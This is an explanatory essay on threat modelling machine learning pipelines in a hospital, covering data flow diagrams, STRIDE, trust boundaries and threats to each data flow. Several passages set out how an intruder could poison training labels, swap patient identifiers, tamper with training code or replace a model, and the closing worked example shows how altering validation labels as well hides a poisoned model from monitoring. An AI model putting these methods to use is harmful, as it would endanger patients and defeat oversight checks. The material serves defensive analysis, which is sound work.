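# Security boundaries in machine learning pipelines: which data flows to protect, and why labelled training data is a target for poisoning

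## Pipelines, labels and security boundaries: the background

A machine learning pipeline is the series of steps that turns raw records into a working model and keeps that model in use. In a hospital, it might begin with scans from the radiology department and end with a prediction on a doctor's screen. Different teams often run different steps on different machines, and data passes between them many times. At each transfer, security engineers ask who could read, change or block the data. To organise the answers, they draw security boundaries, which are lines in a system diagram between parts that an attacker can reach in different ways. The receiver needs to check data that crosses a boundary before using it. The labelled examples from which a model learns are a particular concern, because someone who alters them can change the model without having access to it.

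### Supervised learning and the stages of a pipeline

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that come with the right answer. For example, a hospital that wants software to detect tumours in scans might have doctors mark each of several thousand old scans "tumour" or "no tumour". Each mark is a label, and the scans together with their labels are labelled data. A model that sorts inputs into categories like these is a classifier.

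The model itself is a formula with many adjustable numbers, its parameters. A training program feeds in a scan, compares the model's answer with the doctor's label, shifts the parameters a little so that the error shrinks, and repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times. For scans x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, training looks for parameters θ that make the average error

(1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

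small, where f(xᵢ; θ) is the model's answer for scan i and L measures how far that answer lies from the label. The labels are the standard of correctness here. Nothing in the procedure tests whether the doctor was right.

In this example, doctors produce the labels; other projects hire annotators or run a program that reads the diagnosis out of a patient's record. Jaal and Bahsi, in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2025), examined a similar hospital system for possible attacks. They place labelling in the first stage of the pipeline, data engineering, and note that a labelling platform that consults human experts gives attackers additional ways in.

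Data engineers collect the raw records, remove irrelevant ones, add the labels and often compute features, which are informative quantities such as the width of a shadow on a scan. They then send the labelled data to model training, a flow called the handover. The training team fits candidate models to one part of the labelled data and uses another part, the validation data, to see which candidate makes the fewest errors. In the next stage, tuning, engineers optimise the settings that training does not change, such as how far the parameters may move at each step. The finished model goes into a model registry, which stores models with their versions and descriptions.

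From then on, other hospital software can query the model with a new patient's data and get back a prediction. The last stage is monitoring. A model can lose accuracy after release because the patients or scanners have changed, which engineers call concept drift, or because a software update has introduced a fault. A monitoring program therefore queries the model at intervals with examples whose labels are known, called performance validation data, and compares its predictions with those labels. In Jaal and Bahsi's system, these examples come from the same data engineering stage as the training labels, so an intruder there could corrupt both the model and the data used to check it.

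Some accounts of the life cycle begin with a design stage, where people gather requirements and find out what data exists. Jaal and Bahsi leave it out because it consists of expert work without well-defined data flows, so a method that examines data flows would have little to analyse there.

### What a security boundary separates

Security engineers describe harm by the property that a system loses. *Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and two other Microsoft engineers, defines the three main properties. Confidentiality means that only the people who should have access to data can get it. An eavesdropper who copies patients' scans on their way to training breaks confidentiality. Integrity means that only appropriate people change data and system resources, and only in appropriate ways. A stranger who switches a label from "tumour" to "no tumour" breaks integrity, and so does an authorised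 annotator who does the same on purpose. Availability means that a system is ready when people need it. An attacker who sends a flood of junk queries breaks availability if a doctor has to wait for a prediction.

Deleting data can also violate its integrity. US law defines integrity to include guarding against improper destruction of information, a definition that NIST, the US standards institute, reproduces in its glossary. Someone who quietly removes every scan of a rare tumour from the training set has damaged its integrity, even though each remaining label is correct.

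A security boundary, often called a trust boundary, marks where these properties are most at risk. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* lists typical ones: between the public internet and a private network, between separate virtual machines, and between two processes on one operating system. According to the same guide, calls across a boundary often need authentication and authorisation, and the receiver may have to treat the data as untrusted and validate or block it.

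The handover needs more than one check. Authentication establishes that the sender is the data engineering server. Authorisation establishes that this server is allowed to write to the training set, not just read it. Both checks still succeed if an intruder controls the genuine server, so validation is also needed to check the data itself, such as whether each file is a readable scan, each label is a permitted value, and the number of records matches what the sender announced.

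Adam Shostack, who ran threat modelling in Microsoft's development process, pointed out in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008) that data that has passed a check is trustworthy only for the purpose of that check. This limit matters a great deal for labels, because a format check will accept "no tumour" as a valid label even on a scan that shows a tumour.

Where to place a security boundary is partly a matter of judgement, and Hernan and colleagues call boundaries perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram. Shostack puts one wherever the two sides have different levels of privilege. Jaal and Bahsi place boundaries according to what a malicious person could reach. For example, if a sensor controller and a phone communicate by radio in an area an outsider might walk into, they put a boundary between the two devices.

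The placement of a boundary matters because Jaal and Bahsi treat anything that stays inside one as trusted and don't search it for threats. Hernan and colleagues would spend less effort on a flow inside a boundary than on an exposed one, but they would still examine it, since the designer may have wrongly assumed that two programs share a machine, and situations change. Their approach seems safer, because a second look takes little effort and without it an analyst would miss every threat inside a misplaced boundary.

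### Data flow diagrams

Engineers draw security boundaries as dotted lines on a data flow diagram, which represents a system with four kinds of element. An external entity, drawn as a rectangle, is a person or system outside the designer's control, such as a doctor. A process, drawn as a circle, is running code, such as the training program. A data store, drawn as two parallel lines, holds data at rest, such as a database of scans. A data flow, drawn as an arrow, is data moving between the other elements, such as the handover.

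According to Shostack, Microsoft chose this notation because people understand it easily and because many attacks on software involve data moving through the system. A typical diagram at Microsoft had between 10 and 150 elements.

Hernan and colleagues give rules for spotting a bad diagram, two of which apply directly to labels. The first is that every data store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads from it, because data does not appear from nowhere. The second is that there is always a process between a person and a data store. A diagram that shows doctors' labels going straight into a database has left out the labelling tool, a program that an attacker could tamper with.

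### STRIDE

STRIDE is a checklist of six types of threat that engineers apply to such a diagram. It comes from *The threats to our products*, a memo by Microsoft employees Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) that appeared in an internal company journal. Shostack recalls in *20 Years of STRIDE* that the memo was not public for more than a decade. The memo distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. A threat is something undesirable that could happen, such as a change to the labels. A vulnerability is the weakness that makes it possible, such as a label database without access checks. An attack is what an intruder does to exploit the weakness.

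Each type of threat violates one security property. The pairings below follow *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007), with examples from a pipeline that reads scans.

| Threat | Property it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A rogue program poses as the data engineering server and sends its own labels |
| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder changes labels in the database |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An annotator alters labels, then denies it, and no log can settle the matter |
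| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An eavesdropper copies scans in transit |
| Denial of service | Availability | Junk queries keep the model from answering doctors |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A user who may only view labels gains the power to edit them |

Microsoft's teams at first asked about all six STRIDE threat types for every component in their diagrams, and found this haphazard. They then noticed that some types apply only to some elements. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* gives a table of which types apply to which elements, and Jaal (2024) uses the same table in *Threat Modelling for AI/ML-Based Healthcare Systems*.

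| Element | S | T | R | I | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | × | | × | | | |
| Data flow | | × | | × | × | |
| Data store | | × | × | × | × | |
| Process | × | × | × | × | × | × |

The table leaves a cell blank where a threat doesn't apply to an element. An attacker can impersonate a doctor, and a doctor can deny having done something, but tampering with a doctor means little in a software design. A data store only holds data and has no privileges of its own, so there are none to elevate. Repudiation is a less obvious threat to stores, and an earlier version of the table, in Hernan and colleagues, omits it. It matters because stores often hold logs, and an attacker who floods or erases a log destroys the evidence of who did what.

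With this table, the symbol chosen for an element determines which threats an analyst considers. The handover is a data flow, so an analyst who looks only at the arrow will consider tampering, disclosure and denial of service. They will find the impostor server only when they examine the processes at either end. If a model is drawn as an external entity, the analyst won't check it for tampering, a fault that Jaal and Bahsi find in earlier work on mobile health systems.

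The table reflects the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issues updates. Shostack does not claim that it holds everywhere, and other organisations might extend or replace it. Hospitals have an obvious reason to do so. *Microsoft Threat Modeling and Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a University of Wisconsin–Madison textbook chapter co-written by one of STRIDE's originators, notes that none of the six categories captures physical harm to a patient.

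Analysts can apply STRIDE to a diagram per element or per interaction. In STRIDE per element, they take each entity, process, store and flow in turn and consider the threats listed for that type of element. In STRIDE per interaction, they consider each combination of a sender, a receiver and what passes between them, using a larger table of threats. Jaal and Bahsi define the second method more narrowly, as a review of only those flows that cross a security boundary. They recommend it for large systems but use the per-element method for their own, which is small enough to examine piece by piece. The per-element method produces long lists. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* counts at least 18 threats for one tiny diagram and says that many or most of them are not meaningful, so analysts must still decide which ones are.

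Experiments have found no significant difference in speed or precision between applying STRIDE per element and per interaction. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, gave 45 master's students, in 22 small teams, the design of a home monitoring system. Per-element teams found an average of 2.5 correct threats an hour, and per-interaction teams found 3.57. On average, 40% of the threats a per-element team listed were correct, against 43% for a per-interaction team. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a further test did not show that the methods were equivalent. In the original experiment, reported by Tuma and Scandariato (2018) in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, per-element teams did slightly better on both measures. That experiment did find a significant difference in recall, the share of the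 real threats that a team discovers, which the replication did not measure. The low share of correct answers in the replication is partly due to strict marking, since a threat without a written description counted as wrong. Still, it suggests that beginners' threat lists need a second reader, whichever method they used.

### Conventional and adversarial threats

STRIDE predates the widespread use of machine learning and was designed for ordinary software. Jaal and Bahsi therefore distinguish conventional threats from adversarial ones. Conventional threats, such as malware, unauthorised access or an overloaded server, can affect any computer system. Adversarial threats target the models, the learning algorithms, or the data used for training and validation. They include data poisoning, in which an attacker alters training data to change what the model learns, and evasion, in which small changes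 to an input lead a trained model to a wrong answer. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) further classifies such attacks by the type of learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

A model can be stolen by conventional or adversarial means. An intruder can exploit a network flaw to break into the model registry and copy the model file, which is conventional theft. An attacker can also send the model a large number of queries and build a copy from the answers, an adversarial method called model extraction. This may first require getting around a limit on the number of queries, which is a conventional break-in. In 1999, Kohnfelder and Garg described attacks like this, in which one minor break-in leads to another until the damage is serious.

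Shostack makes a similar point about medical images in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020). Microsoft had described an attack in which added noise makes a healthy X-ray look abnormal to a model, and said that the attacker needs no special privileges. Shostack objected that the attacker still has to put the altered image back into the clinic's image store, which requires write permission. The attack therefore depends on ordinary tampering. Still, Shostack would not expect an analyst without special training to find it using STRIDE, and left open whether such attacks fit STRIDE's six categories or need a separate scheme.

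It is unclear how often an adversarial attack depends on a conventional one. In the 2024 thesis, Jaal claims that threats specific to machine learning always require a conventional attack first. In the later paper with Bahsi, Jaal claims only that this is true in various situations. The weaker claim is better because some attackers already have permission to contribute data. For example, if a hospital trains on images that patients upload, a patient can submit a doctored image without breaking into anything.

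## Drawing the pipeline and placing its three boundaries

Analysts must draw a pipeline before searching it for threats, and much of what they find depends on the drawing. They must decide which symbol represents the model, whether labelling is a separate step, and where the boundaries go. Most earlier studies of machine learning systems did not explain these decisions. Jaal and Bahsi do so for their hospital system, which makes it a useful case, although some of their reasons are stronger than others.

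### The hospital and its diagram

The drawing depends first on how the hospital gets its model. It can query another company's service over the internet, install a model trained by someone else, or train its own. Jaal and Bahsi assume that the hospital trains its own, so their diagram includes every stage from data engineering to monitoring. In the 2024 thesis, Jaal argued that this case covers most of the threats that a hospital with a bought model would face. The later paper is more cautious, noting that a bought product brings risks from its supply chain and updates, and that a cloud service has administrators whom the hospital can only partly trust. A hospital that buys its model would therefore need to change the diagram, as would one that relies on a large language model. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (2025) offers a separate diagram for the latter case.

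The full diagram has two external entities (patients and doctors), ten processes, two data stores and 25 data flows. A patient wears three sensors, which measure blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen. A controller gathers their readings and sends them to an app on the patient's phone, and the app forwards them to the central healthcare system, the program at the core of the hospital's network. Doctors use the central system to look up medical records, which it keeps in a database. The sensors, the controller, the app and the central system are six of the ten processes.

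The machine learning part contains the other four processes (data engineering, model training, model tuning and performance monitoring), one data store (the model registry) and nine data flows.

| Data flow | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Central healthcare system | Data engineering |
| Handover (labelled data) | Data engineering | Model training |
| Trained model | Model training | Model tuning |
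| Model deployment | Model tuning | Model registry |
| Query | Central healthcare system | Model registry |
| Prediction | Model registry | Central healthcare system |
| Performance validation data | Data engineering | Performance monitoring |
| Maintenance query | Performance monitoring | Model registry |
| Maintenance prediction | Model registry | Performance monitoring |

The central system connects the two parts of the diagram. It supplies the raw data that engineers turn into training examples, and it later requests predictions from the finished model. Jaal notes that the raw data could include sensor readings. A reading from a patient's arm could thus pass through a private phone and the central system into the training set.

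### Which element should represent the model

The choice of symbol for the model affects the analysis most, because STRIDE assigns different threats to each type of element. The options compare as follows under the standard table.

| Model drawn as | Threats the analyst considers | Threats the analyst skips |
|---|---|---|
| External entity | Spoofing, repudiation | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege |
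| Data store | Tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service | Spoofing, elevation of privilege |
| Process | All six | None |

Jaal and Bahsi criticise *Threat Modeling for Mobile Health Systems*, by Cagnazzo, Hertlein and colleagues (2018), for drawing its model as an external entity. The choice is easier to understand because the study's aim was to secure a prototype mobile health system, with a focus on authentication and encryption for small devices, and the model was a side issue. An external entity is also a reasonable symbol for a model that a hospital rents from another company, since the hospital cannot protect a file on someone else's servers. The hospital can still check what it sends to that company and what comes back, so the flows to and from the entity need analysis.

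It is less clear how another earlier study, Alatwi and Morisset's *Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), drew its model. The study examined software that watches network traffic for signs of a break-in. Jaal and Bahsi report that its diagram shows data preparation and training as processes but the deployed model as an entity. However, Alatwi's doctoral thesis, *Evaluation and Detection of Adversarial Attacks in ML-based NIDS* (2024), has a chapter on the same subject and treats the machine learning components as processes, because they take in data, perform operations on it and produce output. If the 2022 diagram did the same, the objection does not apply to it.

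Jaal also complains that nothing in that diagram checks the model's performance after release. Alatwi's thesis seems to have the same gap. Its four main components are a source of traffic data, a preparation module, a detection module and a module that responds to detected attacks, and none of them monitors the model. However, the response module covers what happens as a result of a prediction, which the hospital diagram leaves to the doctors.

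Drawing the model as a process leads the analyst to consider all six threats, but it can blur the difference between a file and the program that uses it. Jaal and Bahsi criticise *A Threat Analysis Methodology for Security Requirements Elicitation* (Wilhjelm and Younis, 2020) for this, because its diagram has a single process for the model and does not separate the application software from the place where the model is stored. A hospital can protect a stored file with access rules and a record of its correct contents, but a running program also needs limits on what it may do and how many queries it accepts. With one symbol for both, an analyst can easily overlook one set of remedies.

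Jaal found another gap in the same diagram, which shows the model reading from a data store but not how data gets into the store. Hernan and colleagues' rule that every store needs a writer would have exposed this. The omission is serious in a machine learning system because whoever writes to the store may be able to poison the data.

Jaal and Bahsi chose the data store symbol. They argue that a model registry resembles a database because it answers queries from other parts of the system, does not usually start connections, and does not deal with end users. This choice leads an analyst to consider whether the model could be stolen or replaced, which the entity symbol would have hidden.

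The comparison with a database is imperfect, though. In Jaal's questionnaire for expert reviewers, data stores "do not modify the data, they only store data". Yet the thesis describes the registry as creating predictions from the data it receives. To do that, a program must load the model file and run it on a patient's data, which makes the program a process by any usual definition.

An analyst who leaves this program out misses two plausible threats. One is spoofing, in which a rogue server answers the hospital's queries with invented predictions. The other is elevation of privilege, in which a specially made image exploits a bug in the prediction software and lets the attacker run commands on the server. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* (2020), a security practitioner's analysis of a small image classifier, includes a threat of the second kind. An attacker supplies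 an image that triggers a buffer overflow, in which oversized input overwrites neighbouring memory. The analysis lists this threat under tampering and elevation of privilege, and suggests running the image-processing code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with few permissions.

It would be better to split the registry into a data store for the model files and a process that runs the current model. This adds one element and a few flows, but the analyst then considers all six threats to the program and still accounts for the files. One of the experts consulted for the thesis proposed keeping the deployed model in one store and older versions in another, but that would still leave out the running program.

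### Starting from assets instead of symbols

Analysts can avoid part of this problem by starting with what they want to protect. In *STRIDE-AI*, Mauri and Damiani list the assets of a machine learning system, including its data, models and tools. For each asset, they ask how it could fail, which security property the failure would violate, and which STRIDE threat corresponds. They write that labelled data fails when someone deletes enough examples, adds enough false ones or changes enough labels. These failures violate integrity or authenticity, so the threats to consider are tampering and spoofing.

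In a data flow diagram, spoofing comes up only when the analyst examines the processes at either end of the handover. Mauri and Damiani list spoofing as a threat to the labelled data itself, so their method is less likely to miss an impostor who sends false labels. However, they do not list disclosure for labelled data, which may be acceptable for the power station readings in their case study but would be a serious omission for patients' scans.

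Jaal and Bahsi object that Mauri and Damiani's diagram uses non-standard notation and does not make clear how the threats follow from it. Jaal adds that the diagram lacks processes for data engineering, training and checking performance. These criticisms are fair, but the list of assets makes up for some of what is missing. For example, it includes test cases for checking a model in production, along with ways they could fail. The two methods work well together because a diagram shows where data travels and who might intercept it, and a list of assets helps the analyst notice things missing from the diagram.

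### How finely to divide the stages

Jaal and Bahsi draw data engineering as a single process to keep the case study simple. They acknowledge that an analyst could divide it into smaller processes, such as receiving live data, combining sources and producing charts, and could add a store for raw data or computed features. With only one process, the analyst still considers all six STRIDE threats for data engineering as a whole. But the diagram omits data flows between the steps inside it, so the analyst doesn't examine them.

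In Mauri and Damiani's case study, a renewable energy company collects readings from power stations to predict equipment failures. A device at each station signs the readings by attaching a code that no longer matches if someone changes them. The company adds labels later, on its own platform, and then sends the labelled data to a separate platform for training. The signature therefore exposes altered readings but not false labels. An analyst who drew collection and labelling as one process could easily assume that the signature protected both.

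The same problem would arise in a hospital whose scanners sign their images. The signature shows that a scan is genuine, but it doesn't cover the label "tumour" or "no tumour", which the doctor adds afterwards. A hospital that wants to protect its labels should therefore draw labelling as a separate process, even if it draws the rest of data engineering as one.

Jaal and Bahsi separate training from tuning, following a report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. They point out that two teams, each with its own infrastructure, may carry out the two steps. The separation has little effect on their results, because Jaal lists the same threats for both. It becomes useful if an attacker could reach one process but not the other, since the analyst would then have to examine the flow of the trained model between them.

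More detail also means more work. When Embrace The Red drew the image classifier in Microsoft's threat modelling tool, the tool generated a list of 96 possible threats, many of them repetitive. A sensible compromise is to divide a process only where different people have access to different steps, or where a protection such as a signature covers one step but not the next.

### Placing the boundaries

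Jaal and Bahsi's rule is that boundaries depend on what a malicious person could reach. To apply it, an analyst can ask, for each flow, who could reach the sender, the receiver and the connection between them. The flow needs a boundary if an attacker could control the sender without controlling the receiver, or could reach the connection itself.

Jaal and Bahsi look for threats to each flow that crosses a boundary and to the elements at both ends of it. In the machine learning part of their diagram, each of the four processes and the registry is at one end of such a flow, so a misplaced boundary there would mainly cause an analyst to overlook flows rather than elements.

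The boundaries divide the diagram into six zones, three of which lie outside the machine learning part. The first contains the sensors and their controller. Jaal trusts the flows inside it because the short-range network on a patient's body can be secure. The second contains the patient and the phone app. Jaal trusts the exchange between them because he considers stolen or infected phones unlikely and outside the focus of the thesis. This decision limits the scope of the study and does not follow from the rule, since a thief with an unlocked phone can reach the app. Other hospitals should assess that risk themselves before copying this boundary. The third zone contains the doctor, whose exchanges with the central system Jaal does not trust because of the risk of spoofing and repudiation.

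Of the three machine learning zones, one contains only data engineering, another contains model training and tuning, and the third contains the model registry and performance monitoring. The thesis and the later paper place the boundaries around these zones in the same way but justify them differently.

| Decision | Reason in Jaal | Reason in Jaal and Bahsi |
|---|---|---|
| Data engineering has its own zone | It cannot trust incoming data before processing it | Different teams may handle data engineering and training, and attackers have a particular interest in altering labels |
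| Training and tuning share a zone | ENISA describes the same threats for both | Organisational procedures can protect the model as it passes between them |
| The registry and monitoring are separate from development | Each stage can face different threats and attackers | An attacker may try to change or copy the finished model before it reaches the registry |

Several of these reasons, including attackers' interest in labels, do not follow from the rule about reach. Suppose a single engineer prepares the data and trains the model on one server. The labels are just as valuable to an attacker, but a boundary between the two steps would separate nothing, because anyone who breaks into the server can reach both. The value of the labels is a reason to protect them more strongly, wherever the boundary lies.

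Two processes can face the same threats and still belong inside separate boundaries. Training servers at two unrelated hospitals face the same threats, but an intruder in one hospital has no automatic access to the other. The thesis's point about different attackers is closer to the rule. If outsiders can attack the registry through the central system but only employees can log in to the training server, different groups of people can reach the two systems, and a boundary between them is justified.

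The argument about teams is also sound if each team has its own accounts and machines, but Jaal and Bahsi apply it inconsistently. They distrust the handover because different teams may be on either side of it. They also say that different teams may carry out training and tuning, yet they trust the flow of the trained model between the two. They justify this by organisational procedures, but do not specify them or explain why similar procedures could not protect the handover.

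A hospital should ask the same question about both flows. If one team trains and tunes models on the same server, a single zone is reasonable. If two teams use separate servers, an intruder on the training server could pass a tampered model to the tuning team, so a boundary should go between the servers. Separate teams may not be enough to keep an intruder out, since they may share a platform or include a dishonest employee.

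The zone for operation also rests on the assumption that the registry and the monitoring process are protected. As long as they are, Jaal and Bahsi see no need to examine the maintenance queries and predictions. But both receive data from other zones, so an intruder might get into either. An intruder who controlled the registry could return correct predictions to the monitoring program and wrong ones to the doctors, and the monitoring results would look normal. A boundary between the registry and monitoring would require an analyst to consider this case. One possible remedy is to compare the predictions returned to the monitoring program with a sample of those the doctors received.

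With these boundaries, three of the nine machine learning flows stay inside a zone: the trained model, the maintenance query and the maintenance prediction. The other six, including the handover, are untrusted flows.

### What the diagram leaves out

Jaal and Bahsi deliberately simplified the diagram and name several things they left out. The most important for labelled data are the human experts who add the labels. If the diagram included them as external entities, an analyst would ask whether someone could impersonate a labeller and whether a labeller could deny having changed a label. When labellers log in from home or work for another company, their connection to the labelling tool crosses a boundary, so the labels are already untrusted when they enter data engineering, well before the handover.

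The diagram also has no data store for raw data or computed features, so readers can easily overlook how long the data may sit on a disk. An attacker can alter a transfer only while it is under way, but may have months to alter the data with access to a store. The diagram's central database holds the hospital's records rather than the training set.

The omissions in model development include version control, which records changes to files such as program code. An attacker who can change the training code doesn't need access to the labels, because one extra line could swap "tumour" and "no tumour" as the program loads each example. A check of the label database would find nothing wrong, because the stored labels would be unchanged. An analyst should therefore draw the code repository as a data store, with a flow from it to the training process.

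None of the nine flows carries the results of performance monitoring, and the paper does not mention this gap. Jaal explains that staff use these results to decide whether to investigate or retrain the model, so a report or an alarm must reach them. That flow belongs in the diagram, because an attacker who blocks or alters the alarm can keep a faulty model in use even though the monitoring program has detected the fault.

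Other published threat models list further candidates. Mauri and Damiani include the settings that control training, which someone could alter without touching the data. They also include augmented data, the extra examples that engineers produce by transforming existing ones, for instance by rotating a scan. A check at the handover will not cover any of these examples that are created afterwards.

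Embrace The Red's list of assets is useful because it comes from a system that someone built. Besides the images and the stored model, it includes a notebook, a document of code that engineers run step by step. An attacker could insert code into the notebook that steals data or records keystrokes. The analysis also covers attackers who tamper with third-party code libraries. In the hospital diagram, the source of these libraries should be an external entity with a flow into each process that uses them. Training programs usually depend on many such libraries. Each runs with the program's permissions, so any of them could alter the labels or the model.

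The same list contains two kinds of credentials: a key for the online service that supplies the images, and SSH keys, which are files that let engineers log in to a server remotely. An intruder with enough control over a server can add a new key to those it accepts and keep returning.

Credentials can also show that a boundary is in the wrong place. If the same SSH key opens both the data engineering server and the training server, whoever steals it can reach both, and under Jaal and Bahsi's rule the two servers belong in one zone. The hospital can then issue separate keys, so that the boundary marks a real difference in access, or remove the boundary from the diagram. To find such cases, an analyst should list every person and program that can log in to each machine before placing any boundaries.

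## Which flows are untrusted, one by one

Once the boundaries are set, an analyst can ask how tampering, disclosure and denial of service would affect each of the nine machine learning flows. Most of the entries below for the six untrusted flows come from Jaal. Jaal and Bahsi do not analyse the three trusted flows, so the entries for these are inferred from what the flows carry.

| Flow | From → to | Crosses a boundary? | Tampering | Disclosure | Denial of service |
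|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Central healthcare system → data engineering | Yes | Puts false records into training and validation data | Exposes patients' records | Delays the next training run |
| Handover (labelled data) | Data engineering → model training | Yes | Poisons the next model | Exposes patients' records and diagnoses | Delays the next training run |
| Trained model | Model training → model tuning | No | Makes staff tune an attacker's model | Gives away an unfinished model | Delays the next release |
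| Model deployment | Model tuning → model registry | Yes | Replaces the finished model | Gives away the finished model | Keeps the old model in use |
| Performance validation data | Data engineering → performance monitoring | Yes | Causes false alarms or hides a faulty model | Exposes patients' records | Stops accuracy checks |
| Query | Central healthcare system → model registry | Yes | Leads the model to a wrong prediction | Exposes a current patient's data | Leaves doctors without predictions |
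| Prediction | Model registry → central healthcare system | Yes | Shows doctors a result the model did not give | Reveals a patient's result and helps an attacker copy the model | Leaves doctors without predictions |
| Maintenance query | Performance monitoring → model registry | No | Tests the model on the wrong examples | Exposes patients' data | Stops accuracy checks |
| Maintenance prediction | Model registry → performance monitoring | No | Falsifies the measured accuracy | Helps an attacker copy the model | Stops accuracy checks |

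The six untrusted flows connect different zones, so the receiver has to check incoming data, even though it is usually genuine. Jaal and Bahsi leave out the other three because each stays inside a single zone, which they assume nobody hostile can enter.

Jaal uses attack trees to work out how someone might tamper with a flow. These are diagrams with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it on branches below. On one branch, an attacker sits between sender and receiver on an unprotected channel and passes on altered data (a man-in-the-middle attack). On another, the attacker changes the message wherever it waits along the route, which may be possible even if the hospital encrypts every connection. The tree also includes replay, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. This works when messages carry no time stamp or counter.

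### Raw data

Raw data comes from the central healthcare system, which is relatively easy for outsiders to attack because patients and doctors use it. A change to the raw data can spread further than one made at the handover, because data engineering produces both the training data and the performance validation data from it.

An attacker may not need to forge a scan or a diagnosis to corrupt the labels. Suppose a program takes each label from the diagnosis in a patient's record, and an intruder swaps the patient numbers on two scans. Each scan then gets the other patient's label. A signature from the scanner would not expose the swap unless it covered the patient number as well as the image.

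Jaal lists this kind of problem as "data trustworthiness" and classes it as conventional, but altering the labelled data one step later counts as data poisoning, which is classed as adversarial. The distinction matters little in practice here, since both alterations can put the same wrong label in the training set.

Disclosure is also likely to do more harm on this flow than on later ones. ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) includes anonymisation in pre-processing, which happens after the raw data arrives. An eavesdropper on the raw data may therefore get names that the labelled data no longer contains.

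### Model theft and replacement on the way to the registry

An attacker can replace the finished model's file on its way to the registry without touching the labels or the training program. Jaal points out that the hospital would need time to identify and replace the malicious model, and doctors might rely on its predictions in the meantime.

A signature on the file would let the registry detect a substitute, but it would not stop a replay. An attacker could resend last year's model, which has a valid signature because the hospital released it. If the hospital had since corrected a fault in that model, the fault would return. The registry already records versions, so it can prevent this by rejecting any model older than the current one unless an authorised person has asked for it.

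Theft is harder to notice because it leaves the hospital's model unchanged. According to Jaal, a thief can sell the stolen model or study it to plan further attacks. With a private copy, the thief can try thousands of slightly altered scans until one fools the model, because the hospital's query limits don't apply.

Jaal lists misuse of the model and loss of intellectual property among the consequences but omits the risk to patients' privacy. Elsewhere in the thesis, Jaal cites a 2014 study by Fredrikson and colleagues of a model that helps doctors choose a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Someone who had the model and some demographic information about a patient could predict the patient's genetic markers. A hospital should therefore protect the model file as carefully as its medical records.

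Encrypting data in transit does not stop an attacker who can log in. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on machine learning operations, describes research by IBM's X-Force security team on three commercial platforms, including Microsoft's and Google's. The team found that attackers with valid credentials could steal models and training data from these platforms, or poison the data.

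### Queries, predictions and the importance of availability

An attacker can carry out an evasion attack by tampering with a query, and can prepare for one by eavesdropping. Jaal and Bahsi explain that an attacker who collects enough queries and predictions can train a shadow model, an imitation of the real one, and use it to find changes to a query that fool the real model.

Tampering with a prediction is simpler. An attacker who can alter the reply only has to change "tumour" to "no tumour", and needs no knowledge of the model. The model is unaffected, so testing its accuracy would not reveal the attack. If the doctor copies the false result into the patient's record, it may later be used as training data.

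Predictions can also reveal something about the patients in the training set. In membership inference, an attacker queries the model to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the hospital trained the model only on cancer patients, a positive answer reveals that person's diagnosis. In data reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover some of the training records. Jaal assigns both threats, along with model extraction, to the prediction flow, but someone who only listens to that flow has limited means of carrying them out. The attacks work better if the attacker can choose the queries, so NIST treats query access as the capability that enables them. Limiting who may send queries, and how many, is therefore at least as important as encrypting the replies.

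Availability matters much more for queries and predictions than for training data. Suppose a hospital retrains its model once a month and sends it 200 scans a day. If an attacker blocks the handover of training data for a day, the next model may be a day late, but the current one still works. If the attacker blocks queries for a day, doctors have to assess 200 patients without the model's predictions. Jaal rates denial of service as minor for raw data and the handover but important for queries, because doctors need queries all the time.

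An attacker with only query access can also slow the model down by sending inputs that take an unusual amount of computation. NIST calls these energy-latency attacks, a type of availability attack. Limiting the number of queries gives incomplete protection, because a few such inputs may be enough.

The low rating for training data has exceptions. A delay is serious if doctors are waiting for a new model to replace a faulty one. It also matters more if the hospital trains continually on recent data, since ENISA lists interrupted data streams as a possible cause of failure. An attacker who blocks only some records may cause no delay, but the model then trains on a distorted set of examples, which violates integrity.

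### Performance validation data and its shared source

Jaal argues that tampering with performance validation data has no immediate effect on how the model works, though false results might cause unnecessary retraining and reduce staff's trust in the monitoring. This is correct for the model's parameters, which validation data does not change.

However, the argument covers only false alarms, and altered labels can also suppress a warranted alarm. Jaal acknowledges this in a later passage on monitoring, where inaccurate validation data could keep a poorly performing model in use. Leaving a fault undetected may be as dangerous for a patient as introducing a new one.

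An intruder in data engineering, which supplies the labels for both training and validation, can also make the two sets agree. A validation set might contain 1,000 scans, 60 of which show a small tumour. A sound model detects the tumour in 54 of these 60 and classifies 896 of the other 940 scans correctly, so its accuracy is 95%. The monitoring program raises an alarm if accuracy falls below 93%.

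Suppose an attacker relabels small tumours as "no tumour" in the training data. The retrained model misses all 60 small tumours in the validation set but does as well as before on the other scans. These misses lower the reported accuracy unless the attacker also relabels those 60 scans in the validation data, in which case the misses are counted as correct.

| Model | Validation labels | Small tumours marked as correct | Reported accuracy | Alarm |
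|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Honest | 54 of 60 | 95.0% | None |
| Sound | Altered | 6 of 60 | 90.2% | False |
| Poisoned | Honest | 0 of 60 | 89.6% | Justified |
| Poisoned | Altered | 60 of 60 | 95.6% | None |

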